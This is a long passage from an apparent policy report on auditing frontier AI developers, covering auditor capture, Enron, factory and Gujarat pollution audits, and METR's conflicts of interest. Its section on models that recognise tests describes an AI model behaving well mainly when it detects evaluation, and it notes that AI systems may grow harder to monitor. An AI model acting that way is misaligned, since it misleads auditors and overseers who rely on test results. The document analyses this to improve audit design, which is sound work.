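AI companies can already obtain a certificate similar to the environmental one held by the plants in the last section. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and documents an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification is evidence that the organisation has such a system, but not that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that has excellent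 documents but still deploys a biased hiring model, and an audit of the management system will not catch the bias.

Brown works for BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms and trains auditors, so he has a commercial interest in more technical audits. He still considers ISO/IEC 42001 valuable for its own purpose. A company with nobody responsible for AI risk probably has worse problems than one with a certified management system. Proxy compliance begins when a customer accepts the certificate as proof that a product is safe.

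Audits required by law can have the same weakness. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits covering their recommendation and moderation algorithms. According to Brown, most requirements in the early audits were procedural. Auditors asked whether a platform had a process for managing risk, documented its systems adequately and followed its own policies. Large accountancy firms could answer these questions, but they and other auditors struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any agreed criteria. Each firm had to devise its own from the text of the law.

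Before the results of those audits were known, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors might standardise the new practice in ways that eroded the law's aims. They studied the legislation, companies' responses to consultations and the services that audit firms advertised. They feared that the methods researchers had developed for probing algorithms could be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines.

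Brown draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks accountants' general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, already provides sound rules on evidence, independence and reporting, and that what is missing is criteria for the behaviour of AI systems. Terzis and colleagues worry more about who will supply those criteria and what habits they will bring. Both could be right. The standard lets auditors go beyond procedures, but a firm with a deadline, few engineers and no agreed technical criteria will find procedures much easier to audit.

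### Audits against the developer's own rules

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, the criteria often come partly from a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. The framework might list dangerous abilities, the tests for them and the safeguards that each result should trigger. The developer can therefore choose an easy test, set a threshold that no current model will reach, or limit its promises to models that it releases to the public. That limit would exclude models that only its own staff use, although, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm without reaching an outside customer.

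These audits have some value. A developer usually knows its systems better than any legislator, and a published framework gives outsiders a promise to hold the developer to. An auditor who finds that the developer broke that promise has found something important. Outsiders can also criticise a weak promise more easily once it is published.

An audit that only checks whether developers kept their promises rewards them for promising less. Suppose one developer promises to run twenty safety tests on each model and completes eighteen, while another promises five and completes all five. The first gets a report listing two missed tests, and the second gets a clean opinion. If customers read only the conclusions, the first developer has a reason to promise only eighteen tests next year, or five. Strict auditors make this worse because they are more likely to notice the two missing tests.

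Brundage and colleagues propose that developers be audited against not only their own policies but also applicable regulations and industry best practices. They also want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria, rather than only validate an approach the company has chosen. In the example, an auditor with that freedom could report that the second developer had kept all its promises but that five tests were too few. How well this would work depends on the quality of the outside standards, and best practice in a young industry may be little more than what the leading companies happen to do.

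### Models that recognise tests

Auditors who test a model's behaviour directly avoid many of these problems, but they have to infer how it behaves in ordinary use from how it behaves in tests. If the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, good results may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently, but the auditor can no longer assume that it would behave as well in real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations in real use, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. In 100 tests, it would fail to recognise about ten and misbehave in about two of those. The same number of tempting situations in real use would produce about twenty incidents. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would see no incidents and could not distinguish it from a model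 that always behaved well.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had correctly measured emissions during the test, but researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the difference by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

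Volkswagen committed fraud, because people at the company arranged for the cars to cheat. A closer parallel to proxy compliance is the legal and once common practice of tuning cars for a fixed laboratory cycle, which made their official fuel figures better than those drivers achieved on the road. With an AI model, nobody needs to plan the deception. A developer could train a model on many test-like tasks, reward it for behaving well in them and run the auditor's tests in good faith, and the model might still learn to behave well mainly in situations that resemble tests. An investigator would find no line of code that told the model to do this, although access to the model's internals might help.

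The problem may also get worse as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts at developers, governments, universities and non-profits to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Expert interviews cannot establish how fast this will happen, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found signs of it in its own tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Auditors should therefore not assume that a test that worked on one model will work on the next.

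### Narrowing the gap, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to measure outcomes. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on researchers in corporate social responsibility to study what companies' programmes do for the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out. Similarly, an auditor of a hiring tool could find out how the people the tool selected performed in their jobs, and an auditor of a medical system could count the diagnoses that later proved wrong.

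Such evidence arrives late and costs money to collect, often from people who would prefer to keep it private. It is also least available for the most serious risks. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, an auditor needs roughly 300,000 independent uses without a failure. When even one failure would be a disaster, the auditor can't wait for outcomes and has to rely on proxies. An outcome measure can also become a target, as with the number of people helped, which the charity's donors presumably thought was an outcome.

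Auditors can also vary their tests or run them without warning, as restaurant inspectors do. A developer cannot tune a model to questions it has never seen. An auditor might combine a fixed set of tests, which allows comparison between developers and across years, with a new set of similar difficulty. If a model did much better on the fixed set, the gap would show roughly how much of its score on that set came from familiarity with the tests.

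But the auditor has to write new tests continually, keep them secret and retire them once they leak. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to contest an unfair result or for other researchers to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where possible, but they also want to protect the criteria against gaming, so auditors would have to compromise between the two. If a model can recognise artificial situations, the tests must also closely resemble real use. That may mean building a convincing copy of a company's computer systems, or borrowing records of real conversations, which puts privacy at risk. Testing on live systems is more realistic still, but a failed test could harm customers.

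Letting auditors set the criteria addresses the cause most directly, because the developer no longer chooses its own measure. An auditor who thought the cyberattack quiz was worthless could replace it with an attempt to break into a realistic network. But this requires auditors who understand attacks as well as the developer's engineers do, and Brown observes that the firms best able to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, while assurance firms often lack the skills to test AI systems. Audits also become harder to compare, because two competent auditors may choose different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model. A common standard would make audits comparable, but it takes years to write, and developers would then know in advance what to optimise for. And if the developer can choose its auditor, it can choose one whose criteria it expects to meet.

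## Captured auditors: how dependence bends judgement

A captured auditor is one whose judgement favours the auditee because of money, career, social ties or a shared outlook. When a developer chooses its own auditor, even an honest one may be lenient because it wants to be hired again next year. A captured auditor can report less than it should despite having good criteria and plenty of access.

An auditor can be captured in four main ways. It may want the auditee's future fees. It may hope to sell the auditee other services, such as consulting. Its staff may have friends at the auditee or want to work there. And the two may think so much alike that neither notices a problem an outsider would see. These pressures often occur together, but removing one can leave the others in place. A charity that refuses all fees can still employ people who hope for a job at the company they audit.

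### What an honest report costs

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Discovering a breach depends largely on the auditor's skill and effort, while reporting it depends on what the auditor stands to lose.

In a second paper that year, DeAngelo explained where the loss comes from. An auditor has to learn how a new client works, so the first audit costs the most. Auditors competing for the client bid less than that cost and expect to recover the difference later. Suppose the first audit costs $500,000, each later one costs $350,000, and the fee is always $400,000. The auditor loses $100,000 in the first year and then gains $50,000 a year for as long as the client keeps it. If the client can end those gains by switching auditors,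 it has some power over what the auditor reports.

In another invented case, an auditor finds a serious fault at a client whose future business is worth $1 million to the auditor. An adverse report would cut the chance of keeping the client by 60 percentage points, an expected loss of $600,000 (0.60 × $1,000,000). If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone later exposes the fault and the auditor pays a $5 million penalty, an expected loss of $250,000 (0.05 × $5,000,000). The auditor therefore expects to lose $350,000 more by reporting the fault than by staying silent.

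A reform could change any of the four quantities. For each, the third column of the table gives the value at which an auditor no longer gains by staying silent, if the other three stay the same.

| Quantity | In the example | Silence stops paying at | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the client's future business | $1 million | about $417,000 | A limit on how long an auditor serves one client |
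| Fall in the chance of keeping the client | 60 points | 25 points | Someone other than the auditee choosing the auditor |
| Chance of exposure | 5% | 12% | Outside checks on auditors' work |
| Penalty | $5 million | $12 million | Heavier legal liability |

Smaller changes can be combined. Cutting the 60 points to 30 and raising the chance of exposure to 6% would make the two expected losses equal. Raising the penalty has a limit, because an auditor with $2 million in assets cannot pay $12 million.

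DeAngelo argued that a large auditor has a further reason to be honest, because if it is caught covering up for one client, its other clients may leave. Suppose exposure would cost the auditor a tenth of its other clients, each also worth $1 million. With ten other clients, the expected cost of silence rises only to $300,000, so silence still pays. With 100, it rises to $750,000 and the auditor does better to report, with the switch from silence to reporting coming at 70 other clients.

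Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that the argument depends on a significant learning curve in auditing, which nobody had demonstrated. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a fault very vague. They considered tests of whether the largest firms provided better audits suggestive but inconclusive.

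Another difficulty is that the people who write a firm's reports can have different incentives from the firm. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) points out that a partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival does not. Suppose that, at the auditor with 100 other clients, the partner in charge would personally bear 10% of the loss if this client left, but only 1% of the firm's losses from exposure. Her expected loss would be $60,000 if she reported and only $7,500 if she stayed silent, so she would gain from silence even though her firm would be better off if she reported.

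### Shopping for an opinion

Audit results can be biased even when every auditor is unbiased. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), every agency gives an honest but imperfect rating, but issuers can collect several and publish only the best, so the ratings that investors see are too high on average. The bias grows with the complexity of the asset, because agencies disagree more about complex assets.

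Shopping for a favourable opinion can weaken even the strong audit described at the start, in which auditors catch 80% of developers with bad practice. A bad developer has a 20% chance of passing that audit. If it can hire three such auditors, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publish only a favourable report, its chance rises to 1 − 0.80³, or about 49%. If good developers do the same, the chance that a developer with a clean opinion has bad practice rises from 8% to 17%. Three full audits would be expensive, but a developer could achieve something similar by asking candidates about their methods before hiring one. Shopping helps only if auditors make different mistakes, and AI auditors probably disagree a good deal because they have few agreed methods.

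Rating agencies may also inflate their ratings to win business. In a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), this is more likely when many investors take ratings at face value, and competition can make matters worse by giving issuers more agencies to choose from. Historical evidence suggests that who pays affects ratings. Standard & Poor's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1974, a few years after Moody's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's ratings had been lower than Moody's for the same bonds, and that the gap disappeared after the change.

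### Other services, and the case of Enron

By 1999, according to Moore and colleagues, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Such sales make a client more valuable, so the auditor stands to lose more by reporting honestly. If consulting added $2 million to the $1 million client in the example, the expected cost of an adverse report would triple to $1.8 million.

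Accountants replied that consulting taught them how a client's business worked, which made them better at auditing complicated accounts. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Moore and colleagues cite three studies suggesting that high consulting fees biased auditors, but they call that conclusion controversial and cite six more papers from the dispute.

The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after reducing its reported profits by about $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron paid Andersen roughly $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for services other than the audit, and many people concluded that Andersen had kept quiet to protect its fees.

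Yet $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen had more other clients to lose than almost any other auditor, so by DeAngelo's argument it should have been among the least tempted. It lost nearly all of those clients in 2002. Studies cited by Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) also count against a simple link between fees and leniency. They found that auditors report more conservatively on clients that are large for the office handling them, perhaps because a failure there would be so damaging.

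Staff also moved between Andersen and Enron, which gave the two firms a common identity and auditors a reason to think about their next job. Andersen's Professional Standards Group, an internal watchdog, saw the problem and made recommendations about the Enron account, but the firm's leaders overruled them. Fees may well have mattered to the partners closest to Enron, but we cannot separate their effect in a single case from the effects of careers, friendships and earlier decisions that nobody wanted to reopen.

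### Bias without bad intent

The auditor in the worked example knows about the fault and calculates whether to hide it. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception. They use the term "moral seduction" for pressures that build up gradually and slant professionals' conclusions without their noticing.

Dependence first affects an auditor's judgement through selective perception. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and professional auditors behave much like other people in this respect. An auditor who wants a client's accounts to be sound will tend to read an ambiguous figure as harmless. The structure of an audit adds to this bias, because auditors usually judge a report the client has already written, and people accept a biased proposal from somebody else more readily than they would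 make one themselves. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's safety report at the developer's request is in the same position.

Small concessions can then grow. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who accepts an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done, though the auditor never decided to join a fraud.

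*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes experiments in which affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements. The bias appeared in private judgements as well as public statements, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. They seem to have believed their biased assessments.

If this is right, some of the reforms in the table will work less well than the arithmetic suggests. A larger penalty deters an auditor who knows she is hiding something, but may have little effect on one who sincerely thinks there is nothing to report. Making the client less valuable to the auditor, or less able to dismiss her, works on both because it weakens the reason for the bias. Moore and colleagues do think accountability can help if it comes quickly, from people whose respect the auditor needs and whose opinions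 she cannot guess in advance. Courts are usually too slow to provide this kind of accountability.

Moral seduction is hard to prove in any one audit. In 2000 the accounting industry told American regulators that there was no evidence that consulting had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that unconscious bias leaves no incriminating documents. That is fair, but it also means that a lack of evidence can never count against the theory in a particular case, so testing it requires a large number of audits.

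### Evidence from factory audits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked these suppliers to international brands for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit. Because the company audited the same factories several times, the researchers could compare each factory with itself over time.

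| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-female team, rather than all-male | 0.35 more (6%) |
| Mixed team, rather than all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more (2%) |

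More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference.

The results fit both a financial and a social explanation. But they also show that capture is only part of the problem, since even an independent auditor will miss a falsified payroll if they don't know how to spot one. Seven extra training courses were associated with about one more reported violation, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid.

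Nobody knows how many violations the factories had, so the study measures differences in reporting rather than errors. Payers and teams were also not assigned at random. The buyers nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing company chose teams mainly by language and availability, so a hidden cause is less likely but still possible. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is a stronger test of the effect of payment. The women's counts may be higher partly because most factory workers in these industries are women and, according to auditors, speak more openly to other women.

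Even an effect of 4% or 8% could involve serious harm, because the count gives a blocked emergency exit the same weight as a poorly stocked first-aid kit. The average would look the same whether auditors pleased a supplier by leaving out trivial items, which would do little harm, or by leaving out the exit, which could do enormous harm. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Karachi, some of them behind locked exits, a few weeks after auditors had certified it. The auditors had failed to detect or report the danger, although Short and colleagues do not trace that failure to capture.

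### What ties AI evaluators to developers

Much of the evidence on AI concerns METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, because it has written openly about its own conflicts. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. But METR now assesses developers from the inside, so it faces many of the pressures an auditor would.

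Those developers are few, and much of the work is at their discretion. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic's safety policy promises outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". The strong inference is that this weakens the protection DeAngelo expected from a large client list. With the invented figures, an auditor needed 70 other clients before honesty paid. An auditor that served only the six companies in the White House accord would have only five others. Even if it lost all five when exposed, the expected cost of silence would be $500,000, less than the $600,000 cost of reporting. A big accounting firm with clients in other industries would have more to lose, but it might know less about AI.

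An evaluator that takes no fees still depends on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field in which developers decide who may use their models and in what form, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. The clearest sign that this affects evaluators' work is METR's statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced how it designed the exercise, including an option for companies to leave silently. There is no documented evidence on whether the same need has ever softened a conclusion about risk.

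OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, named this free access as an example of a conflicting incentive and said that several developers provided it even when no evaluation was under way. A developer that withdrew its tokens would therefore disrupt METR's other work as well as the developer's own evaluation. Other groups do take developers' money. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists the research group's commissions, which include model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and work for METR.

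Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same pool. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with developers for researchers. She worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked there before he began promoting audits. A past job does not prove bias, and former insiders may know better where to look. How often evaluators' staff move to developers, and whether the prospect of such a job makes them more lenient, is still a matter of inference. Brundage and colleagues consider the risk serious enough to want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

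Auditors who work inside a company form closer ties with its staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The conversations that make an audit informative also create these friendships, so the risk is hard to avoid. The factory study suggests that familiarity reduces reported violations, but nobody has yet measured this at an AI developer.

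Some donors to auditors have also invested in AI developers. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part. There is no evidence that either man has tried to influence METR's findings.

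A shared outlook is harder to document. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, while ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. METR prototyped the approach that many developers have since used for their safety frameworks. An evaluator that helped invent an approach may find it harder to conclude that it is inadequate. Conversely, people who joined an evaluator because they fear a catastrophe might exaggerate signs of one, or pay too little attention to ordinary harms such as biased hiring.

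Evaluators have taken steps against some of these pressures. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. Barnes once said it was open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, but METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. Outsiders can't check everything, because the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into levels from public to highly restricted.

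Moral seduction is a reason to be wary of any evaluator's account of its own integrity. In 2000 a representative of American accountants assured regulators that "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." METR's admission that its relationships affected its work is more believable, and more useful to a reader deciding how far to trust a report. During three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, as Charnock and colleagues report. This shows that a dependent evaluator can find and report faults, but not how many it leaves out. To estimate that, researchers would need repeated audits of the same companies by teams with different ties, as in the factory study. So far there have been only a few such assessments at any frontier developer.

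## Independence: who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor's independence depends largely on who can select it, pay it, dismiss it and review its work. In the auditee-pays model, the auditee selects, pays and can dismiss the auditor, and often nobody reviews the auditor's work. Other arrangements divide these powers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The regulator may choose the expert itself, but the firm still pays.

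Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if the auditee has no influence on its judgement, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider would see no reason to suspect any. Those who rely on an audit can observe only the appearance, so most rules deal with visible things such as shareholdings, fees and past jobs. An auditor can satisfy every formal rule and still make up its results, or look compromised and still report honestly, as Ernst & Young did at the Nike factory in Vietnam.

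### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

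The safeguards failed, and plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken them all.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. The test covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for the audits. A lottery moved 233 of them to the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one.

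Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

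Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the old system had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it passed and was presumably less conspicuous than a very low one.

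These figures show that the audits gave the regulator almost no information about dust. Auditors failed only seven of every 100 plants. Even if all seven were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. Without any audit, the regulator could have assumed a 59% chance that a plant was over the limit, so a pass lowered that chance by at most about three percentage points.

| | Old system | New system |
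|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra passes in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution in the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

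About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they made honest audits a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give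 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, but two findings offer clues. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors reported more accurately on plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently been re-checked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply keep the higher fee. Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, and without a higher fee, an assigned auditor could not afford to take the samples. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on Gujarat's results.

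Pollution is also easier to re-check than AI safety. Two competent teams using the same equipment at the same outlet should get similar numbers. But if two teams disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, one may have been careless, or they may have chosen different tests. Paying AI auditors to match a re-check could teach them to guess what the other team would say. Re-checks would work better for questions with definite answers, such as whether the developer ran a test before releasing a model.

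The auditors in Gujarat must often have known that they were inventing numbers, so the experiment provides less evidence about auditors who are sincerely biased. It also lasted only two years, so auditors had little time to start colluding with the people who re-checked their work.

### Taking choice and payment away from the auditee

If someone else assigns the auditor, the auditee can neither shop for a lenient one nor threaten to replace it. Car inspections provide further evidence that this matters. In studies cited in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), car owners chose lenient inspectors and avoided emissions stations that had failed their cars. The paper compares audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and concludes that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or a central fund should pay them.

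Assigning auditors by lottery requires enough auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialised outside organisations evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If only two of those organisations could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a lottery between them would give little protection.

Paying auditors from a pool has a limited effect if the audited company still chooses them, because they need to please that company to be hired again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore proposes changing both who chooses auditors and who pays them. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and its administrator would select, assign and pay the auditors. Neither companies nor auditors would help govern the fund. Some of the money would go into a reserve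 for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditors could veto.

Existing models for such a fund are only partly comparable. American companies pay compulsory fees to support the body that supervises their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards reviews of their products, but a government agency carries out those reviews. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is funded through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board needs Meta to keep adding to the trust, a weakness that a compulsory levy would avoid.

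The cost would be small by the standards of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months and based mainly on direct evidence would cost $1 million or more. A fund that paid for one such audit a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would need at least $6 million a year.

In their appendix on alternatives to the auditee-pays model, Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes sectors and through industry-wide levies. Insurers are attractive because they lose money when an auditor underestimates a risk. But an insurer has little reason to pay to study risks it doesn't cover, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to suit the everyday risks of using AI better than the highly uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

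The evidence is so limited that they recommend none of these models, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. An audit that the auditee pays for can reach only the second of their four assurance levels. The third requires another source of payment, along with monitoring that is not yet feasible. Some of the people behind both proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI and could earn money from such a system.

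### Rotation, other services and careers

Rotation limits how long an auditor can serve one client, which reduces the future fees at stake and gives friendships less time to form. The factory audits suggest that familiarity matters a little, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. An auditor that had to leave one plant still needed other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency would have helped.

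Rotation also wastes expertise. Raji and colleagues point out that an AI auditor might need a long time just to understand how data moves through a large platform's housing advertisements. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to rotate, but not the firm. One study in Raji and colleagues' survey found few benefits from rotating partners, although companies corrected past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes. They also cite research on food safety, where frequent contact may make inspectors more expert but also easier to pressure or bribe.

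With the invented costs used earlier, five years with one auditor would cost $1.9 million, while a new auditor every year would cost $2.5 million, and each would have to learn the basics. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they must learn a complicated business. A single long term that the auditee could neither end nor renew would preserve most of the expertise and remove much of the financial pressure, but auditors could still become friends with the people they audit.

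A ban on selling other services makes each client less valuable to the auditor. It can also stop auditors from reviewing controls they helped design, a conflict Desai warns about. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later. In another study, emissions stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But a study of expert reports for takeover targets found no loss of quality. The proposal for a pooled fund would forbid auditors to sell advice on fixing the faults they find, so a developer would have to find a second firm that understood its systems.

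Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit. They also want cooling-off periods, which would weaken the influence of a possible future job. But the field is so small that a long wait could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent developer employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties. The case for cooling-off periods in AI rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

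Limits on the share of revenue from one client face a similar problem. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord, and equally for each, would earn about 17% of its fees from each one. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, at least until auditors have more clients outside the frontier companies.

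### Accrediting and supervising auditors

Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every scheme they surveyed in which the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does much less about dependent ones, such as those in Gujarat, who were all certified. An examination can test whether auditors know how to find a fault, but not whether they will report one that embarrasses a client.

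Hidden tests would strengthen accreditation. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that they don't know which cases are tests. This would test honesty as well as skill, as long as the developer did not tip off the auditor.

American states have begun to set requirements for who can be an auditor. In September 2026 California passed a law that lets a state agency designate evaluators who show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use them. From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits by "competent" and "financially independent" auditors, but its law does not specify who will approve them. If "financially independent" means only that the auditor owns no shares in the developer, developers will still pay their own auditors.

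A supervisor of auditors can improve audits even if auditees still choose and pay their auditors, because bad audits are more likely to be discovered. After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for the auditors of public companies, inspect their work and punish violations. The board could not inspect some auditors, mostly those of foreign companies listed in the United States. A study cited by Raji and colleagues found that the auditors it could inspect did better audits. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, but it fits the signs from Gujarat that re-checks made auditors more careful.

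Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. A government would approve its standards, and the body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To make capture harder, they would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its board and let several governments appoint and remove members.

If the supervisor read only the auditors' files, auditors would learn to improve their files rather than their audits, which is the problem Power described. A better method, which Brundage and colleagues also mention, is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Repeating one audit in five would raise the total cost of auditing by about 20%.

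### When the auditor uses the auditee's AI

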